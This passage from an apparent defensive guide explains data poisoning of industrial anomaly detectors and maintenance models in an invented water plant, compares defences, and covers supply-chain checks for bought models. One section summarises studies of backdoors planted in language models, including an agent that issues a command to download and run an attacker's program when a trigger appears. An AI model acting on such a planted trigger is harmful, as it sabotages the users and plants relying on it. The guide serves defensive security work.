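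The LSTM autoencoder has a related problem, even though its own data stayed in time order. The attack records injected into its training data came from the randomly divided set, which covers the whole attack period, and its test data came from the second half of that period, so some records must be in both. Its fall to 0.440 is valid for an attack that the detector has already learned as normal, but it's a poor estimate for any other attack.

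The clean validation data has the opposite effect, because Ozbek and colleagues used its correctly labelled attacks to reset the alarm threshold after each contamination. A plant with unnoticed attacks in its archive is unlikely to have validation data like this.

The comparison between detectors is also uneven. The team tried 426 versions of the ordinary autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, and chose the final ones partly for how well they withstood similarity-targeted injection. The other detectors, except PCA and the SVM, kept roughly their standard settings. Better settings might change the ranking, but they probably would not protect KNN against five false neighbours.

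All 11 detectors were tested on data from one plant, and the team used about 450,000 of the dataset's almost one million records without explaining the difference. Someone choosing a detector for another plant should repeat the test on that plant's own records. This is practical for many of the detectors, since PCA trained in 1.5 seconds and the slowest, KNN, in under five minutes on a research cluster.

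In their studies, Kravchik and his co-authors attacked only autoencoders, apart from the 70 tests on the convolutional network, and gave the detector a few related signals where a plant might use dozens. Their attacker controlled a single sensor, which probably understates what an intruder with access to the historian could do, but also had full knowledge of the detector, which probably overstates it.

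The two lines of research reached different results mostly because only one screened new readings. In the work by Kravchik and colleagues, screening slowed the attacker, and poisoning took effort. The 2026 experiment had no screening, and 46 minutes of bad records halved a detector's score. A plant that assembles its training file from old exports is closer to the 2026 experiment, and can end up with a poor detector even without a sophisticated attacker.

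### Other models and real plants

These results apply to anomaly detectors, so they don't show how a model that predicts pump failures would respond to errors in the maintenance log. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) covers controllers computed from stored data. It considers an attacker who knows the true system and alters its sensor data without changing the score a detector would assign to the data.

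None of the experiments took place in a working plant, and none of the studies describes a confirmed case of someone poisoning a model in one. NIST's taxonomy and the August 2026 advisory on Siemens PLCs don't describe such a case either.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. A successfully poisoned detector raises no alarm, and the event it misses may look like an ordinary equipment fault. If the plant hasn't kept the training file and the version of the model that was running, investigators can't tell whether the detector was poisoned, badly trained or too insensitive. On the other hand, the experiment on the simulated chemical plant shows how much preparation a hidden attack can take. The experiments show that poisoning is possible under favourable conditions, but a plant can't use them to estimate its probability for a risk assessment.

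## Which defences limit poisoned data, and how far?

Most defences against poisoning either remove suspicious records before training or limit how much any single record can change the model. Others compare the model with evidence from outside its training data. Researchers have tested many of these defences on images, emails or house prices, but few on plant data, so a plant owner often learns more from how a defence works than from its published test results.

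### Filtering records before training

An outlier filter removes the records that least resemble the rest. In the invented water plant, a filter could cut the historian's records into half-hour stretches, measure how far each is from its nearest neighbours, and drop the most distant 1%. It would remove a stretch in which the level sensor stuck while the pump was running if that happened just once, because the stretch would have no close neighbours. But if the sensor stuck ten times at the same height, those ten stretches would be close to one another and the filter may keep them all.

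Filters that remove unusual records assume that false records lie far from clean ones. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), this assumption fails when an attacker groups false records together or designs each one to look normal. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed false records that could pass several common filters. Adding false records equal to 3% of a spam detector's training data raised its error from 3% to 24%. Many older attacks were not designed to evade filters and failed against them, so testing a filter only on those attacks overstates the protection it provides.

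Poisoned data is no easier to filter out of signals that change over time. The backdoor in *BadTime* (2025), which targets models that forecast several related signals, worked with 1% of the training samples poisoned, and two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at spotting its trigger. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, the attacker rescales and shifts the measurements as they arrive. This leaves their anomaly score unchanged, so a filter that used the score would treat the false data like clean data.

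*TimeGuard* (2026) trains a forecasting model on a pool of records that appear reliable, and updates the pool throughout training. On three datasets, fewer poisoned samples entered the pool than when records were selected only by how well the model fitted them. The comparison covered one forecasting model and one type of attack, and it doesn't show that the pool stays free of poisoned samples.

Filtering can also remove valid data that the detector needs, even when nobody is attacking. If the plant drains its tank once a year for cleaning, the data from those hours will look unlike the rest of the archive, and a filter may drop it. The detector would then raise a false alarm at every cleaning. Before training starts, someone should check what the filter removed.

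### Limiting the pull of each record

Robust estimators, such as the median, keep unusual records but reduce their effect. If a tank's level is 50% on six days and a false reading shows 92% on the seventh, the weekly mean rises to 56% while the median stays at 50%. This protection ends when most readings are false, because an attacker who falsifies four of the seven readings can set the median to any value.

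Models that learn from several measurements need more complex methods. Huber regression penalises large errors less than ordinary regression does, so one extreme value can't dominate the fit. TRIM trains a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, trains again on those and repeats. SEVER removes records that have an unusual effect on the model's parameters.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on loan, heart disease, housing and appliance-energy data. The attacker didn't know which defence was in use, but accepted doing less damage to make the false records look more normal. Against the stealthiest version of the attack, most of the defences left the model less accurate than having no defence.

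The researchers think this happens because the false records pull the model towards themselves until the genuine records have the larger errors, and TRIM discards those instead. In a simple artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the records were false, even though the researchers had given it the exact number to remove. In a four-month archive from a plant with one level sensor, a month of false readings would make up a similar share of the level data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that plants often buy sensors from only a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one sensor may be able to compromise many with little extra effort.

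Their own defence, BayesClean, calculates a range of uncertainty around each prediction and rejects records outside it. False records that disagree with the genuine ones widen the range, which makes the method less likely to discard good data. BayesClean did better than most alternatives when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false. But they designed the attack against an undefended model, so the result doesn't show how BayesClean would perform against an attacker who had planned for it.

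Robustness usually costs some accuracy, because a model that largely ignores rare records also ignores rare but real behaviour. In the August 2026 benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, the LSTM autoencoder beat PCA on clean data but lost far more under contamination. If p is the chance that the archive is contaminated, each detector's expected F1 score is its clean score minus p times its worst loss, and the two are equal when:

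0.881 − 0.442p = 0.813 − 0.045p

This gives a break-even p of about 17%. The autoencoder is the better choice on average below that value, and PCA is better above it. The calculation favours PCA because it assumes that any contamination causes the worst measured loss. Nobody can estimate p precisely for a given plant, but gaps in the maintenance log are a good reason to assume a higher value.

### Tighter thresholds and longer windows

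A lower alarm threshold forces the attacker to move in smaller steps. The reserve tank's detector, for example, accepts a weekly mean within 5 points of its moving baseline. With full resets, an attacker who takes the largest possible steps can make the detector accept a level of 70% after three weeks. Reducing the margin to 2 points extends this to nine weeks. The attacker still succeeds, but the operators have more time to notice. The smaller margin also means that ordinary variation causes more false alarms.

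On the SWaT recordings, Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms. On the invented tank, that threshold would allow an error of only 5 cm. A working plant would probably need a higher threshold because of seasonal changes and wear.

Longer input windows also slow the attacker down, but they make detection slightly less accurate. The average F1 score for detecting attacks on SWaT fell from 0.846 with single records to 0.824 with windows of 40.

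Kravchik and colleagues also ran a short-window and a long-window detector in parallel, so that an alarm from either would expose the attack. They tested this only on artificial signals. The table shows how many batches of false readings the attacker needed for attacks of two sizes, expressed relative to the signal's normal range.

| Detector | Attack of 0.4 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 records | 5 | 8 |
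| Window of 22 records | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The attacker succeeded in every case, but hiding the larger attack from both detectors took almost eight times as many batches as hiding it from the short-window detector alone.

### A limit that does not move

The attacker can move the reserve tank detector's baseline, which is a more serious weakness than its margin. The plant can fix this by also raising an alarm whenever a weekly mean is more than 5 points from the 50% baseline set at commissioning. The first false week moves the baseline to 53%. The second week's mean of 56% is only 3 points above the latest baseline but 6 above the original, so the alarm sounds in week two. If the detector instead sets each new baseline by averaging the old one with the weekly mean, the alarm sounds in week three.

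A wet spring that reduces demand and raises the true level to 56% triggers the same alarm. The detector can't distinguish the two cases, so someone must investigate, for example by measuring the depth by hand. If the rise is real, the plant may set a new fixed baseline. Whoever can authorise that change can also move the limit, so the plant needs to review it as carefully as it would a retrained model.

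An attacker who knows the limit can hold the false mean at 55% indefinitely, so the fixed limit caps the error but does not prevent it. Widening the limit to 10 points would avoid most seasonal alarms but would also let an attacker hide a false reading of 60%.

A neural network can have a similar cap built in. The detector that Kravchik and colleagues tested scales normal readings to between −0.5 and 0.5, and its last layer can't produce a value outside −1 to 1. On the invented tank, whose level normally stays between 2 and 3 m, the detector could never reconstruct a level above 3.5 m. With a threshold of 20 cm, any reading above 3.7 m would raise an alarm, however long the attacker had poisoned the training data. The cap doesn't help detect a sensor stuck at 2.5 m, because that value is well inside the permitted range.

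### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that a limited amount of poisoning can't change a particular result. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained such a proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by dividing the training data into parts that share no records, training a separate model on each part and letting the models vote.

Suppose 50 models examine a stretch of readings from the tank, and 40 vote for an alarm and 10 vote against. If each false record reaches only one model, 14 false records can change at most 14 votes, so the alarm would still sound by at least 26 votes to 24. A fifteenth changed vote could produce a tie, and a sixteenth could reverse the result. The proof holds regardless of what the false records contain or how much the attacker knows.

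The number of poisoned records the vote can withstand depends on how the program assigns records to parts. Levine and Feizi's general method computes the part from the record's contents, so an edit can move a record from one part to another and affect two models. The 40–10 vote therefore withstands 14 added or deleted records but only 7 edited ones. If the program assigns records by something the attacker can't change, each edit affects only one part and the vote withstands 14 edits. Levine and Feizi used this approach for attacks that change only labels, and it would suit a pump-failure model whose labels come from an unreliable maintenance log.

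Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so accuracy falls as the number of models grows. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for general attacks on images. The last column gives the number of added or deleted images that at least half of the test results could withstand.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
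| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

On the harder tasks, adding models reduced the protection as well as the accuracy, because weak models disagree and the votes become close. Wang and Feizi (2023) found in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the number of models a dataset can support depends on its size relative to the difficulty of the task. Computing time was less of a problem. They trained 16 small models in 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for one large model. Predictions took six to eight times as long, but a detector that scores one stretch of data a minute could easily accommodate the delay.

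A much better defence than partition voting may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the most data-efficient models.

### Why one false sensor weakens the guarantee

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting works only if the false records are few compared with the whole dataset. A compromised sensor easily breaks this condition. If the program scatters a month of the sensor's false readings among 50 parts, they reach every model.

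When windows overlap, a single false reading can affect more models than the vote can tolerate. The reading appears in 30 half-hour windows. If the program assigns these to the 50 parts at random, they reach about 23 models on average, well over the limit of 14.

Any processing step that the models share gives poisoned data another route to all of them. If a program scales all level readings by the highest value in the archive, one false reading of 40 m would compress the genuine readings in all 50 parts. Levine and Feizi found a smaller error of this kind in code they had borrowed, which scaled every part with constants from the full training set. They corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each part. A plant would also have to set each model's alarm threshold from that model's own data.

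Dividing the archive by time solves much of the problem. If each of the 50 models learns from a different week and no window crosses from one week into the next, a sensor that gives false readings for 14 consecutive weeks reaches only 14 models. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proved guarantees of this kind, which depend on how long an attack lasts and not on how many records it changes. When each model learns from n periods, an attack that lasts t periods can reach:

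affected models = t + n − 1

With four weeks of data per model, an 11-week attack affects 14 models, so the extra data shortens the guaranteed protection by three weeks. But with only one week per model, a model trained on a week in July may classify ordinary January demand as abnormal. Unpoisoned models will then disagree, which makes the vote closer and the guarantee weaker.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on news headlines, which their models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the classifications could provably withstand attacks lasting up to six to nine months. The single-model baseline classified only 54% of headlines correctly. Nobody has shown that sensor data would give similar robustness margins.

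The proof also assumes that an attacker can't choose the timestamps of false records. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder who falsifies live readings for a few weeks. But someone with an administrator's account on the historian could edit one hour in every week and put false records in the training data of all 50 models, unless the plant's integrity controls exposed the edits.

A vendor with records from 50 sites can divide them better by training a separate model on each site's records. A 40–10 vote on whether a pump will fail would then keep its result even if an attacker corrupted every record from 14 sites. The protection would still fail if one contractor corrupted the logs it maintained at 20 sites. The method also guarantees only that the result stays the same, even if 40 models wrongly predict that the pump is healthy.

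### Tracing a bad decision to its records

Influence tracing starts from a known mistake. An analyst estimates how the model's decision would change if each training record were altered or removed, and ranks the records by that effect. If the detector missed a sensor stuck at 2.5 m, the top-ranked records might be a group from 12 March, and an engineer could compare them with that day's maintenance log.

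A nearest-neighbour detector's score is easy to trace because it comes from a few identifiable training records. In the 2026 benchmark, this was one of the detectors that contamination harmed most, so being easier to repair partly makes up for that weakness.

For other models, a method called DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items) looks for the training records that contribute most to errors on a small set of trusted data. In regression tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, it performed poorly on the housing data but well on the rest. These tests are weak evidence of how DUTI would perform in a plant because their data had no time order and came from outside industry.

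A plant could trace errors with a reference set, which is verified data kept apart from the training data. The set must include the kind of event the model gets wrong. A set of only ordinary pump cycles wouldn't expose a detector that handles those cycles perfectly but misses stuck sensors. Tracing is also harder when thousands of slightly false records each contribute a little to an error, since none stands out.

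### Can a plant remove the influence without retraining?

Deleting false records from the training file doesn't repair a trained autoencoder, because its parameters already reflect them. Further training on accurate data might gradually correct the model, but a detector that screens its own training data can prevent that correction. Once false readings have moved the reserve tank's baseline to 65%, accurate readings raise an alarm, and the detector excludes them from its next update. The baseline then stays wrong until someone resets it.

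*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* mentions another method, which identifies backdoor attacks early in training and then reverses the training on the poisoned data by changing the parameters so that the model fits that data worse. This requires identifying the poison first, and it could also damage what the model learned from similar genuine records.

Some designs allow an exact repair. A nearest-neighbour detector compares new readings with stored records, so its owner can delete the false ones. With partition voting, the owner can retrain only the models that received false data, or leave them out of the vote.

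For a small detector, methods that remove the influence of poisoned records without a full retraining save little time. Ozbek and colleagues trained their LSTM autoencoder in about 140 seconds on a research cluster. Once staff know which records are false, they can retrain without them and be sure that those records no longer affect the model. If they don't know, they should return to a version trained before the suspect period or collect new, verified data. Removal methods could be more useful for a vendor's large model, which takes longer to retrain and which the plant usually can't retrain itself.

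### Comparing the data with independent evidence

Checking records against a physical model, such as a tank's mass balance, can expose false records that look statistically normal, but it misses constant errors and attacks that falsify all the signals consistently.

A second sensor measuring the same level would reveal a constant error in the first. If each sensor is accurate to 1 cm, a difference of 10 cm between them can't be ordinary measurement error. But Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults, not targeted attacks, because they usually have the same location, protection and supplier. Someone who can tamper with one can probably tamper with the other.

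The second sensor should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. The plant could pair an ultrasonic sensor above the water with a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, buy them from different suppliers, and connect the second one to a separate logger. If both sent their readings to the same historian, its administrator could alter both records. A small plant may find it cheaper to have someone measure the depth by hand each week and keep the results on paper, although this would probably miss an error that lasted only a few hours.

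### When the attacker knows the defence

Secrecy gives only temporary protection, because staff leave and vendors publish manuals. The attacker in the SWaT experiments knew the detector's parameters and succeeded in most tests, so thresholds and windows mainly delay an attack. A fixed limit and a partition vote give more lasting protection because they restrict the effect of whatever false data the attacker chooses.

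Researchers are extending such guarantees to other training methods. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates an upper limit on the damage from an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts the false data in response. This resembles the threat to a detector that retrains on live readings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calculates the exact worst case for one training procedure, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of records. A plant that used it would have to repeat the calculation each time it retrained the model. These guarantees depend on a stated limit to what the attacker can change, and an attack that has falsified a plant's only level sensor for a year may already exceed that limit.

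The table ranks the defences by how much attacker access each can withstand, from most to least. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above and doesn't reflect value for money. Filtering, for example, ranks last but is cheap and can remove obvious accidental errors.

| Rank | Defence | Access it can withstand | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent sensor with separate records | Control of the main sensor, the PLC, the historian and the training file | Access to both sensors or both sets of records |
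| 2 | Fixed limit | Control of all training data and full knowledge of the rule | A false change within the limit, or permission to move it |
| 3 | Partition vote, 40 to 10 | Control of all records in 14 of 50 parts and full knowledge of the method | False data in more parts, or a shared processing step |
| 4 | Influence tracing | Permission to add false training records, but no access to the reference set | A mistake that the reference set doesn't reveal |
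| 5 | Tighter thresholds, longer windows, paired detectors | Control of one sensor for a short time | Patience |
| 6 | Robust estimators and outlier filters | Permission to add a small share of conspicuous false records | False records that resemble normal ones |

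## How should a team check a model it did not build?

Filters, partition votes and influence tracing all need access to the training data, and the buyer of a finished model rarely gets it. The invented water plant buys its pump-failure model from a vendor, so its staff have to judge the model from the files and answers the vendor supplies. The purchase brings in more than a model:

- the weights, which are the learned parameters, in one or more files
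- code libraries that load the weights and do the calculations, mostly written by other companies or volunteers
- often a pretrained component, which another developer trained for a general purpose and the vendor adapted
- the effects of training data that the plant never sees, here the records of 50 other sites
- an update channel, through which the vendor can replace any of these parts
- often a cloud connection that carries plant readings to the vendor's computers

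The tank's anomaly detector can avoid most of this, because the plant can train a small autoencoder on its own records.

### Files that run code when someone opens them

Many developers save models with Pickle, a Python format that can store instructions along with the model's numerical weights. The computer runs these instructions when it opens the file, although loading weights should not require running a program. Any malicious instructions run with the permissions of whoever loaded the model, before anyone has tested it. On an engineering workstation, those permissions may include changing the PLC's program.

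Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models exploiting this weakness in Pickle were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Others were still appearing a year later. The count doesn't show how often an industrial buyer would encounter one, but attackers do use the method in practice.

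Keeping software up to date doesn't fully solve the problem. Newer versions of Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, have a safe mode that blocks code hidden in model files. According to Smith and Ingram, they still load files from older versions unsafely, so a current library can run code from a file in an outdated format. A plant should therefore refuse old file formats as well as old libraries.

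Safer formats leave out the code. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a short description of them. An ONNX file describes the network as a series of standard operations. A vendor that works with Pickle can usually convert the weights before delivery. The new file still needs a program to run it, and if that program is the vendor's own Python code, someone has to review it like any other software. Converting the file also doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights.

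Libraries can bring in malicious code too. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package to Python's public index with the same name as a component used by test versions of PyTorch, another machine-learning library. The installer used the attackers' package instead of the real component, and the package collected usernames and files and sent them out. A plant can reduce this risk by asking the vendor for a fixed set of library versions with their hashes and installing them without an internet connection.

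### What a signature on a model shows

Someone can also change the weights while the file is stored on a server or being sent to the plant. To make such changes detectable, the vendor signs the file's hash with a private key, and the plant checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is identical to the one the key's holder signed. An unsigned hash on the download page is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. The plant should get the public key by a separate route, for example with the signed contract.

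The server should check the signature every time it loads the model. A check only at download would miss weights that somebody altered on the plant's server later. The plant also needs a record of which version it has approved, because last year's model still has a valid signature and anyone could reinstall it.

Vendors often compress a model to fit a small computer near the equipment, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. The compressed file has a different hash and needs its own signature. The compressed model can also behave differently from the original. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression triggers a hidden behaviour, so the plant should test the compressed version it will run, even if the vendor has tested the original.

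A signature, like a dataset's hash, can't reveal corruption that happened before it was created. If 5 of the 50 sites supplied false maintenance logs, the resulting model would still pass the plant's signature check.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary test data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger. Suppose the pump model reports a failing pump as healthy after an unusual sequence of starts that occurs in one record out of 10,000. A test on 1,000 records has about a 10% chance of including that sequence. If it does, the single wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

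Smith and Ingram recommend checking pretrained models with tools that look for backdoors. If a tool finds one, the team has good reason to reject the model. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean, because a tool can miss triggers unlike those its designers had in mind. Asking whether the model needs the pretrained component may be more useful. If the vendor can train a version without it that predicts failures almost as well, the plant no longer has to trust the component's developer.

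### The 250-document experiment

Developers first train language models on text from the public web, a stage known as pretraining. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. But in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI developer Anthropic found that 250 documents could be enough (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). For their largest model, 0.1% of the training text would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

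The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and trained every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

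The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a harmless behaviour. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict. Text was already visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably work at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text.

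Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The poisoned examples taught the model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of these examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The pretraining experiments did not include the realistic fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Anthropic says in its announcement of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder behaviours, such as planting flaws in code.

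### What later experiments found

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harmful behaviour through the whole training process. The researchers poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The table shows how often it appeared in the finished agents.

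| Poisoned documents | Models tested | Requests that produced the command at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five, of all three sizes | 0% |
| 2,500 | Four, of all three sizes | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Three, one of each size | 0.6% to 20.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the text) | 4 billion parameters, rare characters as the trigger | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the text) | 4 billion parameters, an ordinary file path as the trigger | 92.7% |

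The first three rows come from single training runs, and repeated runs in the same study varied widely, so the small differences mean little. The zeros in the first row still matter because they show that the 2025 number does not apply to every behaviour. The last row is worrying because a file path containing a company's name can appear in a user's own request, so an attacker would not need to reach the plant to set off the backdoor. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

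Experiments have produced mixed results on whether later training removes such poison. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, training on people's preferences between answers barely changed the attack's success rate, and larger models were easier to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, found that clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during the fine-tuning just before it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured a bias towards one of two names. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The three experiments planted different behaviours at different stages, so they don't contradict one another outright, but a vendor can't assume that its own clean training has repaired a poisoned base model.

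The number of poisoned examples needed is also not always constant in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) taught models to answer someone named Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples, but the effect of 1,500 persisted even among 400,000 clean examples.

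### Assistants that write PLC code

These results apply to language models, so they reveal little about the pump model or the tank's detector, which learn from sensor records. They matter more to an engineer who asks an assistant to write the program that stops the pump at 3 m. The 2025 study greatly weakens any claim by a vendor that its assistant learned from too much text for a few bad documents to affect it.

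PLC code may be more exposed to data poisoning than most subjects. Kersting and Rummel (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, observe that general models can write standard PLC code but lack knowledge of individual manufacturers' function blocks, which are ready-made pieces of code. If little public text covers a manufacturer's blocks, a few hundred false documents could make up a large part of what a model learns about them. This is an inference that none of the experiments above tested.

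They also do not show that 250 documents would make an assistant write a dangerous pump program. A model can easily learn to produce gibberish or a fixed command, but a useful sabotage program would have to fit the rest of the plant's code and look correct to an engineer. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts in this way.

The plant also has an advantage with generated code, because an engineer can read it before it runs. Kersting and Rummel's assistant compiles the code in the chat window, which catches invalid code but not valid code that does the wrong thing. A short simulation can miss that kind of error too. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes malicious logic that passes commissioning tests because its trigger never occurs in normal operation.

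Formal verification can find such logic. An engineer writes a rule, such as "the pump is off whenever the level is 3 m or higher", and a program searches mathematically for any combination of inputs that breaks it. If the code contained an extra condition that kept the pump running on one particular date, the search could find that date before it arrived. The method has trouble with some kinds of loop, and it checks only the rules it is given. It works the same way whether a person or an assistant wrote the code. In the invented plant, the separate level switch at 3.8 m is a further safeguard.

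An assistant that can run commands on the engineering workstation needs tighter limits than one that only writes text. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating such agents, giving them as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to confirm risky operations.

Maintenance advice is harder to check because no compiler or rule applies to it. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) reports the closest experiment, in which a poisoned language model misclassified security alerts. A maintenance assistant with a similar fault could advise the crew to postpone replacing a worn seal. The crew should check any advice to postpone a repair against the manufacturer's manual. Advice to inspect something needs less scrutiny because an unnecessary inspection does little harm.

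### A bill of materials for the pump model

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software components inside an AI product. It developed from the software bill of materials, which records a program's components and their versions. CISA considers the minimum elements to be the same for AI as for other software, and refers to its 2025 list, which was then a draft for public comment. For possible additions specific to AI, it points to *A Shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the G7's cybersecurity working group. A vendor might therefore meet the minimum by listing only the software, so the plant should ask separately for a list of the training data.

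An entry for the invented pump model could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Pump-failure model 4.2, released 3 August 2026 |
| Suppliers | Vendor (original model), integrator (adaptation to this plant) |
| Weights | One safetensors file, 8-bit, with its hash and the vendor's signature |
| Pretrained component | General time-series model 1.3 from an outside developer; training data unknown |
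| Original training data | Sensor records and maintenance logs from 50 sites, 2018 to 2025; each site's crew supplied the labels |
| Adaptation data | This plant's maintenance log, 2021 to 2025, with its hash |
| Software libraries | 14 libraries, with exact versions and hashes in an attached list |
| Location | Server at the plant; no cloud connection |
| Author of this entry | Vendor, 3 August 2026 |

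The list is most useful when someone discovers a problem elsewhere. If a researcher finds a flaw in one of the 14 libraries, the plant can tell within minutes whether it has the affected version. If the vendor learns that one site mislabelled its failures for two years, it can identify every product trained on that site's logs. An entry marked "unknown" also helps the owner see which part nobody has vouched for.

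But the vendor writes the list, and the plant can confirm only some of it. The plant can compare the hashes with the files it received, but it can't do the same for the records of the 50 sites because it never receives them.

### Questions to settle before buying

CISA tells owners to demand transparency from OT vendors and lists the topics to cover. The table presents these topics as questions to ask before accepting a model, with answers that would suit the invented plant.

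| Question | A good answer | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | On a server at the plant | Notice and consent before the vendor moves it |
| What data does it send out? | None, or a short list of named readings | The route, encryption, storage country and deletion date |
| Does it work offline? | Yes, with no time limit | No licence check that stops it when the connection fails |
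| Can the operator switch off the AI features? | Yes, at the plant and at any time | Ordinary alarms and controls keep working |
| How will the vendor report faults? | By direct notice to a named person | A deadline, and a duty to report bad advice as well as security flaws |
| May the vendor train on plant data? | Only with written permission | A separate permission for each purpose |

The question about faults needs the most careful wording. A normal disclosure policy covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. CISA also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. Suppose the vendor discovers that its model overlooks bearing wear in pumps that start more than 20 times a day. The tank's pump starts 24 times a day, so the fault would affect it, but an ordinary policy might not require the vendor to tell the team because the fault is not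 a security flaw.

Permission to train on plant data is difficult to withdraw, because deleting the maintenance log doesn't change a model the vendor has already trained on it. Before the first export, the owner should decide whether to allow training.

Staff can easily confirm some answers. They can disconnect the server from the internet during a trial to see whether the predictions continue, and check the firewall's log to see what the product tries to send. For things they can't observe, such as security at the vendor's offices, CISA suggests asking for proof of regular audits.

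### When the vendor refuses

A utility that serves 360 people has little bargaining power, and a large vendor may offer only its standard contract. The utility should then focus on terms that limit the damage a bad model can do. An off switch and offline operation protect the plant whether the fault came from an attacker, a careless site or a software bug. A full list of datasets is less urgent if the model only advises the crew and can't write to the PLC.

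Neighbouring utilities can put the same questions to a vendor together, or buy as a group, since a vendor may answer a group even if it ignores a small customer asking alone. An integrator with many customers can sometimes get answers that a single plant can't.

If the vendor won't say what it does with plant data, the utility should assume that the vendor trains on it. The utility can still use the product by exporting only the pump's readings, once a week over a one-way connection, and receiving the predictions as a report. A weekly report is frequent enough for a model that makes predictions 30 days ahead.

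The plant may not need the model. An alarm could sound when the pump is running but the inflow meter shows less than 5.5 m³ an hour, compared with 6 m³ for a healthy pump. The alarm would detect gradual wear but not a sudden electrical failure, and it would have no training data, cloud connection or hidden components. A spare pump on the shelf would cover many of the failures the alarm missed.

Refusal is harder to deal with when the AI comes inside equipment the utility has to buy, such as a replacement PLC. The utility can leave the AI feature off, block its outside connections at the firewall and keep the old control program as a fallback. If the feature can change the pump's commands and the vendor won't allow it to be switched off, the utility should buy a different PLC, because it may have to use the one it chooses for 10 to 15 years.

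## How should a model be tested and confined before it is connected?

A plant's operator has to test a model on the plant's own readings, because signatures and a vendor's answers can't show how the model will behave on them. The operator should assume that the tests will miss some faults. Confinement limits the damage those faults can do.

### Six tests in order

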